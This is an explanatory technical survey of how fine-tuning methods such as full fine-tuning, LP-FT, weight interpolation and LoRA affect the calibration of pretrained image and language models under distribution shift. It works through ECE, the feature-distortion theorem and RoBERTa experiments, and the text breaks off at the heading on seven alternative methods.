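# How the choice of fine-tuning method affects the calibration of pretrained models under distribution shift

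## Calibration, distribution shift and the fine-tuning methods compared

Calibration is the agreement between a classifier's confidence in its predictions and the share of those predictions that are correct. If a well-calibrated model labels a thousand images with 80% confidence each, about 800 of the labels are correct. Calibration matters wherever someone acts on the confidence, for instance when a hospital sends low-confidence cases to a doctor.

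Large neural networks pretrained on broad data are often fairly well calibrated, even on unfamiliar data. But developers usually fine-tune such a network before using it, by training it further on a smaller labelled dataset for one task. He, Chen and Zhu (2023), in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, found that this step made a language model overconfident, especially on text from a source other than the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning methods differ in which parameters they train, and they harm calibration to different degrees.

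### From an input to a confidence

A classifier of this kind has two parts. The larger part turns an input $x$ into a vector of numbers, the features. The last layer, called the head, is linear: it multiplies the features by a matrix and returns one score per class. These scores are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

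A model predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.67. Doubling all three logits raises it to 0.87. The predicted class stays the same, so the overall size of the logits (the logit scale) can change confidence without changing accuracy.

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for each example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. If the first class is correct in the example above, doubling the logits cuts the loss from 0.41 to 0.14. A model that already classifies every training example correctly can therefore keep lowering its loss by scaling up its logits. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, offered this as an explanation for the overconfidence of modern networks. In one of their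 image classifiers, test error fell from 29% to 27% during part of training while the loss on the same test images rose, because the probabilities got worse even as the network chose the correct class more often.

### Measuring calibration

Write $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. Perfect calibration then means

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1].$$

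No finite test set can check this directly, because hardly any two predictions have exactly the same confidence. The usual workaround is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the $n$ test predictions into $M$ bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \big| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \big|$$

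Suppose a model makes 100 predictions, 60 at 0.9 confidence and 40 at 0.6. It gets 45 of the first group right, which is 75%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 15 percentage points. It gets 22 of the second group right, or 55%, so the gap is 5 points. The ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points.

Here the ECE equals mean confidence minus overall accuracy (78% − 67% = 11 points) only because the model is overconfident in both groups. If 26 of the 40 less confident predictions had been right, the model would be underconfident by 5 points in that group. The ECE would still be 11 points, but mean confidence would exceed accuracy by only 7.

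A reliability diagram shows the same information bin by bin instead of as one number. It plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence, so a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal and an overconfident model's points fall below it. The plot doesn't show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap in a nearly empty bin can look more important than it is.

A model can have an ECE of zero and still be useless, for example if it always gives 50% on a two-class task with equally common classes. Many studies therefore also report the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is the cross-entropy loss averaged over test data and penalises errors as well as misplaced confidence. If the 100 predictions above come from a two-class task, their NLL is 0.67, and the 15 confident mistakes account for just over half of it. Replacing the two confidence levels with the true success rates, 0.75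 and 0.55, lowers the NLL to 0.61 without changing any predicted class. However, a drop in NLL alone doesn't show whether the model became more accurate or better calibrated.

The standard fix for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number $T$, chosen to minimise NLL on held-out data. A $T$ above 1 lowers confidence, and no value of $T$ changes which class is predicted. Guo and colleagues used it to cut the ECE of a 110-layer image network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, from 16.5 points to 1.3. They assumed that the held-out data and the test data come from the same distribution. Under distribution shift that assumption fails, so a temperature chosen on the held-out data may be wrong for the test data.

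ECE is also noisier than its decimal places suggest. Each bin contributes an absolute gap, so chance deviations that might otherwise cancel add up. If a perfectly calibrated model makes 20 predictions at 0.8 confidence in one bin, the bin's accuracy varies between samples with a standard deviation of about 9 points, and a deviation in either direction raises the ECE. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated classifier with 200 test examples and 15 bins, using a version of ECE that squares the gaps. The estimated error was systematically large even though the true error was zero.

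Fewer bins would reduce this noise, but overconfident and underconfident predictions can then cancel out within a bin, which underestimates the calibration error. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) reports such underestimates even with 15 bins, for some combinations of dataset and model. Roelofs and colleagues found that the least biased number of bins grows with the size of the test set, and that bins with equal numbers of examples do better than bins of equal width. *V-ECE* (2026) replaces the bins with a trained classifier that estimates how often the model is right at a given output.

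Most comparisons of fine-tuning methods still use equal-width bins, but the number of bins varies. Guo and colleagues used 15, while He and colleagues used 10. A difference of about a point on a few hundred test examples is therefore weak evidence, and so is a small difference between results from two papers. ECE's bias is also largest for perfectly calibrated models, so it tends to understate how good the best methods are.

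### Distribution shift

In-distribution (ID) test data come from the same source as the fine-tuning data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) test data are for the same task but come from a different source. "OOD" is a loose term, and *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Oh, Lim et al., 2023) narrows it to covariate shift. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, changes, while the classes and the probability of each label given the input, $P(Y \mid X)$, stay the same.

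In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, then tested them on other image collections with the same classes, including one of sketches and one of paintings, sculptures and other renditions. A drawing of a lemon looks little like a photograph of one, but the correct label is still "lemon".

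For text, a common pair starts from questions on the website Quora. The model learns to decide whether two questions ask the same thing, and then has to recognise paraphrases on Twitter. Shrey Desai and Greg Durrett used this pair in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (2020), along with two others that later studies reused. When they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, its accuracy was 90.0% on Quora and 86.2% on Twitter, a modest loss. Its ECE went from 3.1 points to 9.6. (Strictly, covariate shift is an idealisation here, since the people who labelled the two datasets may not have agreed on what counts as a paraphrase.)

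Work on larger language models mostly uses multiple-choice questions. In *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned on elementary science and common-sense questions. They tested on similar questions from another benchmark, which they call a smaller shift, and on subjects such as law and engineering, which they call a larger one. More recently, *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) follows the same pattern, fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on the easier part of a science benchmark and testing it on the harder part and on two other question sets.

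Many papers also use "out-of-distribution" for inputs that belong to none of the task's classes, but these are a different problem. For example, He and colleagues gave their paraphrase model passages from Wikipedia, which are neither paraphrases nor non-paraphrases. Such inputs have no correct label, so accuracy and ECE are undefined on them, and one can only check whether the model's confidence is suitably low.

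"Out-of-distribution" is also relative to the fine-tuning data. Wortsman and colleagues avoid the term because a pretrained model that hasn't been fine-tuned has not trained on the reference dataset, so neither test set is in distribution for it. Its pretraining data may well have included many sketches.

### The methods

Full fine-tuning trains every weight in both the features and the head, and the head usually starts from random values. It is the default method and needs the most memory, because the training software has to store gradients and optimizer state for every weight. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) puts the hardware requirement at roughly ten times that of running the model. Full fine-tuning also produces a complete copy of the network for each task.

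Linear probing followed by full fine-tuning (LP-FT) first trains only the head, with the pretrained features frozen, and then trains the whole model starting from that head. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that the first stage takes so little compute that the total is close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. They recommended LP-FT for its accuracy on shifted data, but that accuracy doesn't by itself show how LP-FT affects the model's confidence.

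Weight interpolation takes a weighted average of the pretrained weights $\theta_0$ and the fine-tuned weights $\theta_1$, $(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$. Wortsman and colleagues call their version WiSE-FT and suggest $\alpha = 0.5$ as the default. It requires no training beyond fine-tuning, and running the averaged model takes the same compute as running either original. The pretrained model must already be able to do the task. CLIP, an image model trained on captioned pictures from the web, can do this because its text encoder can build a classification head from the class names. Used this way without fine-tuning, it is called a "zero-shot" model.

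Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction to some of the weight matrices, each correction being the product of two thin matrices. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, reduced the memory needed to train the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The correction can be added to the original weights after training, so the finished model runs no slower. Thinking Machines calculated that LoRA needs slightly more than two thirds of the computation of full fine-tuning per training pass, and found that it learns equally well on small and medium-sized datasets.

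After LoRA training, Laplace-LoRA keeps the trained adapter weights unchanged, fits a Gaussian distribution around them to represent uncertainty about their values, and averages the model's predicted probabilities over that distribution. When plausible adapter weights give different predictions for an input, the averaged prediction is less confident. Yang and colleagues measured about 1–5% more memory and about 10% more time than LoRA alone, but they ran the slowest step ten times during training. They estimate about 1% extra time if it runs once.

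### What "preserving" calibration means

Each of these methods except full fine-tuning keeps part of the pretrained model or at least changes it less, so it might also preserve the model's calibration on shifted data. Preserving calibration can mean that the fine-tuned model's OOD calibration error is no worse than the pretrained model's (the strict sense), or only that it is lower than after full fine-tuning (the weak sense). For example, if a pretrained model has an ECE of 5 points on sketches and full fine-tuning raises it to 15, a method that ends at 9 preserves calibration in the weak sense but not in the strict sense, because it still nearly doubles the pretrained model's error.

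Oh and colleagues apply the strict test by comparing fine-tuned models with zero-shot CLIP. LP-FT and two other methods designed to make fine-tuning robust had better OOD accuracy than the zero-shot model but worse OOD calibration.

He and colleagues compare methods with full fine-tuning, which is a weaker test than comparing them with the pretrained model. For RoBERTa there is a good reason to do this, because before fine-tuning it has no head for judging paraphrases and so no calibration on that task to preserve. They could check the pretrained model only on its pretraining task, filling in masked words. *HypeLoRA* (2026) also compares ordinary LoRA with full fine-tuning.

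That excuse is weaker for a model like Llama 2 7B, which can attempt a multiple-choice question without fine-tuning. Yet Yang and colleagues' shift results for it compare Laplace-LoRA only with other methods applied to fine-tuned models. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) uses the same kind of test and also ranks adapter methods against one another. These rankings can show which adapter is best calibrated, but not whether any of them is as well calibrated as the model was before fine-tuning.

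A pretrained model that is often wrong and rarely confident can have a low ECE, and a fine-tuning method could match it by learning almost nothing. The strict test therefore has to require that a method improve accuracy as well as keep its calibration error on shifted data at or below the pretrained model's.

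## Why fine-tuning changes some features and not others: the two-layer linear network

LP-FT is meant to protect pretrained features from what Kumar and colleagues call feature distortion. During full fine-tuning, the features of inputs that resemble the training data change, while the features of other inputs stay closer to their pretrained values. The model uses the same head for both groups, but training fits it only to the first. Kumar and colleagues proved that this causes OOD error in a two-layer linear network, then looked for the same pattern in image models. Both the proof and the experiments concern prediction error, not confidence.

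### The model and its gradients

The network has two layers and no nonlinearity:

$$f(x) = v^\top B x$$

The matrix $B$ turns an input with $d$ coordinates into $k$ features, and the head $v$ turns the features into one number. The task is regression with squared loss. With the training inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$ and their targets in a vector $Y$, the training loss is

$$L(v, B) = \lVert X B^\top v - Y \rVert^2$$

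Kumar and colleagues study gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps. Linear probing changes only the head, while fine-tuning changes both layers at once:

$$\text{Linear probing:} \quad \dot v = -\nabla_v L(v, B_0), \quad \dot B = 0$$

$$\text{Fine-tuning:} \quad \dot v = -\nabla_v L(v, B), \quad \dot B = -\nabla_B L(v, B)$$

Both start from the pretrained features $B_0$ and a head $v_0$ that is random or zero. The gradient for the features is

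$$\nabla_B L = 2v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X$$

(The main text of the paper prints this with the sign flipped and $B$ untransposed, but the appendix has the correct form.)

The last factor in the gradient $\nabla_B L$ is $X$. If a direction $u$ is orthogonal to every training input, then $Xu = 0$, so $\nabla_B L \, u = 0$ and the features $Bu$ keep their pretrained values throughout training. The output for $u$ still changes because the head $v$ changes. Within the span of the training data, the features generally change too.

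Under gradient flow, the matrix $vv^\top - BB^\top$ also stays constant during fine-tuning, so the head can't change much unless the features change too.

### A worked example

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the effect with a two-dimensional drawing. This example has the same form but uses made-up numbers. The model has one feature, $b \cdot x$, with pretrained weights $b = (1, 1)$. The true function is $y = 2(x_1 + x_2)$, so the feature is perfect and the correct head is $v = 2$. The only training point is $(1, 0)$ and the test point is $(0, 1)$. The true value at both points is 2.

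Linear probing solves $v \cdot 1 = 2$ and gets every input right. Fine-tuning minimises $(v b_1 - 2)^2$, which doesn't contain $b_2$:

$$\dot v = 2 b_1 (2 - v b_1), \qquad \dot b_1 = 2 v (2 - v b_1), \qquad \dot b_2 = 0$$

Multiplying the first equation by $v$ and the second by $b_1$ gives the same right-hand side, so $v^2 - b_1^2$ never changes. Suppose the head starts at $v = 0.5$. The constant is then $0.25 - 1 = -0.75$. Training ends when $v b_1 = 2$, and substituting $b_1 = 2/v$ gives

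$$v^4 + 0.75\,v^2 - 4 = 0$$

The solution is $v \approx 1.29$, with $b_1 \approx 1.55$. The model now fits the training point, since $1.29 \times 1.55 \approx 2$. At $(0, 1)$ the feature is still 1, so the model predicts 1.29 instead of 2. The head $v$ stopped growing before it reached 2 because $b_1$ grew as well.

| Starting head | Final head | Final $b$ | Prediction at (1, 0) | Prediction at (0, 1) |
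|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.29 | (1.55, 1) | 2 | 1.29 |
| 2 (from linear probing) | 2 | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.91 | (0.69, 1) | 2 | 2.91 |

A head that starts at 3 is too large, and fine-tuning corrects the output mostly by shrinking $b_1$. The prediction at $(0, 1)$ therefore ends up too high. A head that starts at 2 leaves no training error, so fine-tuning doesn't change the parameters.

### The theorem

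The general result needs several assumptions. The true function has the form $v_\star^\top B_\star x$. The pretrained features are good, meaning $B_0$ is within a small distance $\epsilon$ of $B_\star$, up to a rotation (both matrices have orthonormal rows). The training inputs span a subspace $S$ with fewer than $d - k$ dimensions, so many directions contain no training data. The shift is large enough that OOD inputs vary in every direction, meaning their second-moment matrix $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$ is invertible. Finally, the row space $R_0$ of the pretrained features must not contain a direction that lies entirely inside $S$. Equivalently, $\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0, S^\perp)$, the cosine of the largest principal angle between $R_0$ and the directions without training data, must be above zero.

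Under these assumptions, the OOD loss of fine-tuning satisfies, at every time $t$,

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}(t)} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)} \left( \frac{\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0, S^\perp)}{\sqrt{k}} \cdot \frac{\min(\varphi,\, \varphi^2 / \lVert w_\star \rVert)}{(1 + \lVert w_\star \rVert)^2} - \epsilon \right)$$

where $w_\star = B_\star^\top v_\star$, $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest singular value of $\Sigma$, and $\varphi^2 = |(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2|$ measures how badly the starting head is aligned with the correct one. If the features are perfect ($\epsilon = 0$) and $\varphi$ is above zero, the OOD loss is never zero. If $\epsilon$ is large, the right-hand side is negative and the bound is empty.

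The proof generalises the worked example. Outside $S$ the features don't change during fine-tuning, so the model can be accurate there only if the head comes close to $v_\star$. The head starts far from $v_\star$, and by the conservation law, moving it close would also change the features inside $S$ and cause errors there. At every point in training, the model is therefore wrong on at least one of the two groups of inputs, so early stopping can't fix the problem, even with OOD data to decide when to stop.

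Linear probing avoids the problem. Kumar and colleagues show that as $\epsilon$ goes to zero, its OOD loss becomes negligible relative to fine-tuning's. But linear probing does worse than fine-tuning on ID data whenever the features are imperfect, because then no head on the frozen features fits the training data exactly.

LP-FT is meant to get both benefits. With perfect features, linear probing finds the correct head and the training residual $XB^\top v - Y$ is zero. Both gradients contain that residual as a factor, so fine-tuning then changes nothing and the OOD loss stays at zero. This guarantee is weak because linear probing alone would have been enough. Kumar and colleagues could not prove an upper bound for imperfect features, where fine-tuning after linear probing would be useful. The argument for LP-FT in practice therefore depends on experiments.

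### Accuracy on ten shifted datasets

Kumar and colleagues trained on six image datasets and tested on ten shifted ones. They used image models from 2020 and 2021, mainly ResNet-50 networks pretrained with CLIP or with MoCo, a method that learns from unlabelled images. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Test data | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, six ID datasets | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
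| Average, ten OOD datasets | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| DomainNet: from sketches to other styles | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| Living-17: new subtypes of the same animals | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| CIFAR-10.1: a close replica of the training data | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |

Full fine-tuning was about 2 points better than linear probing on ID data but 7 points worse on OOD data, and LP-FT had the best average on both. Most of the OOD gap came from three datasets where linear probing led by 18 to 24 points: DomainNet, ImageNet-R (paintings and other renditions) and ImageNet-A (photographs that are hard for classifiers). On the other seven, its average lead was only about 1 point. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the OOD test data to choose the learning rate and stopping point, full fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing, which is consistent with the theorem.

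They also measured how far the features moved. On Living-17, full fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by an average of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. ID features moved further in nine of ten such comparisons, all except full fine-tuning on satellite images. The linear model predicts this direction, but the difference is much smaller than in that model, where features orthogonal to the training data don't move at all. On Living-17, the OOD features moved 89% as far as the ID ones, which is unsurprising because similar images, such as photographs of brown and black bears, are far from orthogonal.

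The difference between methods was much bigger. LP-FT moved ID features about 9 times less than full fine-tuning on the satellite images, 17 times less on Living-17 and roughly 1,000 times less on DomainNet. Some of this difference may be because the best learning rate for LP-FT tended to be lower.

Full fine-tuning should outperform linear probing where the theorem's assumptions fail, and it did in these experiments. It was more accurate on CIFAR-10.1 and on ImageNetV2, a close replica of ImageNet, where the shift is small. It was also more accurate on Living-17 (71% against 66% OOD) when Kumar and colleagues used an older version of MoCo with worse features.

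Whether fine-tuning hurts OOD accuracy depends on the pretrained model and the task. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) compared seven fine-tuning methods on DomainNet and found that linear probing had the lowest OOD robustness, at 61%, and full fine-tuning the highest, at 73%. It started from a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, rather than from CLIP. Kumar and colleagues had warned that ImageNet pretraining alone gives poor features for DomainNet's drawings, and that linear probing might then lose its advantage, so this later result is compatible with theirs.

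### When the task needs new features

A good starting head removes the problem only if the pretrained features are already sufficient. *How to prepare your task head for finetuning* (Ren, Bae et al., 2023) studies the case where they aren't. It defines the "energy" available for changing the features as the average distance, at the start of fine-tuning, between the model's predicted probabilities and the label vector, which has a one for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. On average, the features move by at most a constant times this energy. Longer probing lowers the energy, so the length of probing controls how much fine-tuning can change the features. In a transfer from ImageNet to STL-10, a small set of photographs in ten classes, stopping the probing before it converged gave better validation accuracy than either full probing or none.

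With cross-entropy loss, the energy also never reaches zero, because softmax probabilities are never exactly one. So an ordinary classifier can't have a probed head that leaves the features completely unchanged, like the one in the linear proof.

*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) adds a nonlinearity and a task that requires exactly one feature missing from the pretrained model. Linear probing gives the pretrained features the wrong output weights, because those weights partly compensate for the missing feature. Once fine-tuning learns that feature, the weights have to readjust, and this changes the pretrained features too. In a simulation with 20 pretrained features and 4,000 training examples, LP-FT did well for the first epochs and then got worse. By the end, it had distorted the pretrained features about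 as much as full fine-tuning had.

Two other methods largely avoided this but needed more epochs. One trained the head much faster than the hidden layer, and the other penalised the distance of the hidden weights from their pretrained values. Kumar and colleagues had tried both ideas on Living-17 and found LP-FT better. However, Living-17 is a subset of ImageNet and their model was pretrained on ImageNet images, so it probably needed few new features. Boursier and Flammarion's result weakens the claim that LP-FT preserves features, but they measured regression loss without a shift in the inputs, so it doesn't show how much this matters on OOD data.

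The balance between the layers may matter even before fine-tuning starts. In the worked example, the constant $v^2 - b_1^2$ determined where training ended. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, analyse networks in which each input coordinate has its own two-layer path. Training conserves the relative scale of the layers in these networks too, so the scale chosen before pretraining still affects fine-tuning. Smaller initial weights in the earlier layer let the network both reuse and refine its features. They found related effects in image networks and in transformers trained on modular arithmetic, but again measured generalisation on the fine-tuning task, not on shifted data.

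### From wrong outputs to wrong confidence

The worked example carries over to classification if the output is the log-odds of one of two classes. Suppose that 88% of the labels are positive at both $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, which corresponds to log-odds of 2. Cross-entropy training then ends at the same weights as before, because $v^2 - b_1^2$ is still constant and the loss is still lowest at $v b_1 = 2$. At $(0, 1)$, the model that started from $v = 0.5$ gives the positive class a probability of 78%, so it is underconfident. The model that started from $v = 3$ gives it 95%, so it is overconfident. The model that started from $v = -3$ does even worse. It fits the training point by making both $v$ and $b_1$ negative, and at $(0, 1)$ it predicts the wrong class with 95% confidence.

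So distortion makes the outputs on shifted inputs wrong, but whether they are too large or too small depends on the starting head. The theorem doesn't determine which either, because $\varphi$ depends only on the absolute size of the misalignment. Heads usually start small in practice, so the example, taken literally, would predict underconfidence on shifted data, the opposite of what He and colleagues found in RoBERTa. *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) shows both underconfidence and overconfidence in CLIP, with the overconfidence more severe.

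Overconfidence requires another factor, most likely the logit growth that Guo and colleagues described. Suppose every label at $(1, 0)$ in the training sample is positive by chance, so that training keeps raising the log-odds there. If training stops when the log-odds reach 10, full fine-tuning from $v = 0.5$ gives a 96% probability of a positive label at $(0, 1)$, where the true probability is still 88%. Linear probing has worse OOD calibration in this toy case. It gives more than 99.99%, because preserving the features carries the excess confidence over to the new input in full.

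Ren and colleagues found that as the starting energy rises, features always end up further from their pretrained values, but their length first grows and then shrinks. The size of the head changed little during fine-tuning in their experiments, so longer features probably meant larger logits. If so, a larger change in features can come with either higher or lower confidence.

Real networks show a similar separation between feature preservation and calibration. In *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) compared the accuracy and calibration of the three methods on three of the same kinds of shift. They used root-mean-square calibration error, which squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging and so is never smaller than ECE on the same bins. Like ECE, it doesn't distinguish overconfidence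 from underconfidence. They also measured how similar the features stayed to the pretrained ones on ID data, on a scale where 1 means no change.

| Task | Method | OOD accuracy (%) | OOD calibration error (points) | Feature similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Linear probing | 81.9 | 13.0 | 1.00 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 87.5 | 7.7 | 0.68 |
| | LP-FT | 86.8 | 11.4 | 0.79 |
| DomainNet | Linear probing | 80.1 | 7.4 or 9.9 | 1.00 |
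| | Full fine-tuning | 45.2 | 36.2 | 0.61 |
| | LP-FT | 79.9 | 11.0 | 0.92 |
| Living-17 | Linear probing | 81.2 | 8.8 | 1.00 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 71.7 | 7.1 | 0.78 |
| | LP-FT | 82.6 | 12.6 | 0.99 |

(The paper gives two different values for linear probing on DomainNet. It comes first either way.)

DomainNet fits the distortion account well, because full fine-tuning changed the features most and its accuracy and calibration both became much worse. Living-17 doesn't fit, because LP-FT left the features almost unchanged and had the best OOD accuracy, yet its OOD calibration was the worst of the three methods. Full fine-tuning was 11 points less accurate than LP-FT but had the lowest calibration error.

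Trivedi and colleagues also varied the starting head. They trained the probe on perturbed features, or averaged several sparse probes, and then fine-tuned as usual. On CIFAR-10, this left the amount of feature change almost the same but cut LP-FT's OOD calibration error from 11.4 points to about 8. On DomainNet, the modified heads kept the features slightly closer to the pretrained ones and OOD accuracy hardly changed, but calibration error rose from 11.0 points to between 17.5 and 24.8. The results average only three runs, and the discrepancy in the DomainNet figures is another reason for caution. Still, such large differences in calibration at similar amounts of feature change suggest that the starting head affects confidence in ways that the amount of change doesn't capture.

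Their own explanation adds simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to rely on the easiest cue. To test it, they joined each CIFAR-10 picture to a handwritten digit that always matched its class during training. When they then paired pictures and digits almost at random, full fine-tuning got only 27% right, compared with 77% for linear probing and 75% for LP-FT. The fully fine-tuned model had relied on the digit and largely ignored the picture. Such a model could easily give wrong answers with high confidence when the digit doesn't match the picture, but they report only accuracy for this test.

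Results from language models hint that overconfidence doesn't require much feature change. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that these models become overconfident fastest when fine-tuned on data that match what they already know. Such data presumably require little change in the features, so training can raise confidence instead. The evidence is mixed, however. Removing a quarter of the familiar examples improved calibration on one set of science questions and worsened it on another, and both tests were in-distribution.

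*VERDICT* (2026) provides the closest match to the distortion mechanism in a measure of confidence. It studies a system that extracts information from images and locates the evidence for it, while a separate small model uses the system's internal features to estimate whether the evidence is correct. These features remained useful under shift when the backbone was frozen, but after fine-tuning they made the estimates worse on both OOD datasets. On the fine-tuned features, a linear model fitted on ID data scored 0.493 on shifted data, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of correct above incorrect evidence. A linear model fitted on labels from the shifted data scored 0.911 on the same features. Fine-tuning had therefore kept the information but moved it to a direction that a readout fitted on ID data missed, much as the head in the linear network goes wrong outside the training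 span. These scores measure only ranking, so they don't show whether the stated confidence was too high or too low.

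## RoBERTa on three language tasks: does keeping pretrained features keep calibration?

Experiments by He and colleagues test most directly whether preserving pretrained features keeps confidence accurate. They compared full fine-tuning of RoBERTa with seven ways of keeping the model closer to its pretrained state. They hypothesized that pretrained features support accurate confidence even on unfamiliar text, and that full fine-tuning makes the model overconfident because it destroys those features.

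The tasks and data splits come from Desai and Durrett's *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, which gave some reason for optimism about RoBERTa's calibration. Desai and Durrett compared fine-tuned RoBERTa with two smaller networks in which only the word vectors were pretrained. On HellaSWAG, where the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a described situation, RoBERTa's ECE was 11.9 points, against 19.6 and 40.4 for the smaller networks. But on Twitter paraphrases, one of the smaller networks did slightly better than RoBERTa (8.4 against 9.6).

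Desai and Durrett also tried two calibration methods that don't use pretrained features, temperature scaling and label smoothing. The best temperature for RoBERTa was 1.39 on Quora but 2.79 on Twitter, so a temperature fitted on Quora cut the Twitter ECE only from 9.6 points to 7.9. Label smoothing trains the model towards a probability of 0.9 for the correct class instead of 1. It cut RoBERTa's ECE on HellaSWAG from 11.9 points to 2.1, but raised it from 1.8 to 8.8 on SWAG, the matching ID dataset.

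### Calibration at filling in masked words

For each hidden word, the pretrained RoBERTa assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary. He et al. measured the ECE of these predictions before any fine-tuning. They hid 15% of the words, as in pretraining, and then 30% and 50%.

| Text | ECE, 15% hidden | 30% hidden | 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 (Wikipedia) | 3.9 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
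| SNLI | 3.0 | 3.7 | 5.8 |
| MNLI | 2.7 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Quora | 4.2 | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| Twitter | 7.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 |
| SWAG | 5.7 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| HellaSWAG | 3.2 | 3.4 | 4.8 |

Hiding 50% of the words instead of 15% raised the error by only 0.4 to 3.0 points, even though it changed the model's internal representations a lot. He et al. concluded that the pretrained features represent uncertainty well across different kinds of text.

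However, this calibration may not carry over to classification, because it depends on both the features and the output layer. Fine-tuning replaces the masked-word output layer with a new head for two to four classes, and larger weights in that head would raise confidence without changing any feature.

Pretraining and fine-tuning also use different data. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) suggests that language models don't easily become overconfident at their pretraining task because the corpus is so large and varied. A fine-tuning dataset is much narrower, and the model usually sees each example several times.

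*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives a theory of calibration for models that generate text one token at a time. It predicts that training on individual tokens also calibrates a model's confidence in whole answers if the model can tell in advance how its answers to a question will be distributed. The prediction covers pretraining and supervised fine-tuning with cross-entropy loss, but not reinforcement learning. It also concerns questions from the training distribution, so it doesn't guarantee calibration under shift.

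The masked-word results are a poor guide to which classification datasets the fine-tuned model will be poorly calibrated on. The pretrained model was better calibrated on HellaSWAG text than on SWAG, but after full fine-tuning on SWAG, the classifier's ECE was 1.4 points on SWAG and 8.8 on HellaSWAG.

### What happens to confidence during fine-tuning

He et al. then fine-tuned RoBERTa on Quora questions and tracked its average confidence on Quora, Twitter paraphrases and Wikipedia passages. Confidence rose on all three during training. It exceeded accuracy by more on Twitter than on Quora. Confidence was highest on the unrelated Wikipedia passages throughout training, and was close to 100% there after three epochs.

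Early stopping can't fix this, because the Wikipedia passages had the highest confidence from the start. Temperature scaling doesn't work either. With two classes, the confidence is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-|z_1 - z_2|/T}}$$

so changing $T$ never changes the order of the inputs by confidence. A temperature high enough to make the model unsure about a Wikipedia passage would make it even less sure about every Quora pair that it had rated below that passage.

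He et al. explain the overconfidence with two-dimensional plots of the model's representations. In the pretrained model, texts from different sources formed separate groups. Fine-tuning spread out the representations of texts from the same source but made different sources much harder to tell apart. When tweets and Quora questions have such similar representations, the classifier has no basis for lower confidence on the tweets.

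This differs from the distortion in the two-layer linear network, where features outside the span of the training data stay fixed. Here the features of unfamiliar text moved and ended up mixed with those of familiar text. The evidence is only visual and comes from t-SNE plots, which are designed to keep neighbouring points together but don't reliably preserve larger distances.

The explanation also seems incomplete, because the model was apparently more confident on shifted text than on familiar text. If Twitter and Quora texts had merely become hard to tell apart, it should have been about equally confident on both. The fully fine-tuned model's average confidence on the Quora test set was at most 93.7% (91.3% accuracy plus an ECE of 2.4 points), since average confidence can differ from accuracy by at most the ECE. On Twitter, its average confidence was about 96.2% if it was overconfident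 across the whole range. One possible reason for the higher confidence on the Wikipedia passages is that they look even less like paraphrases than the typical non-matching pair on Quora, which often shares many words.

### The seven alternatives

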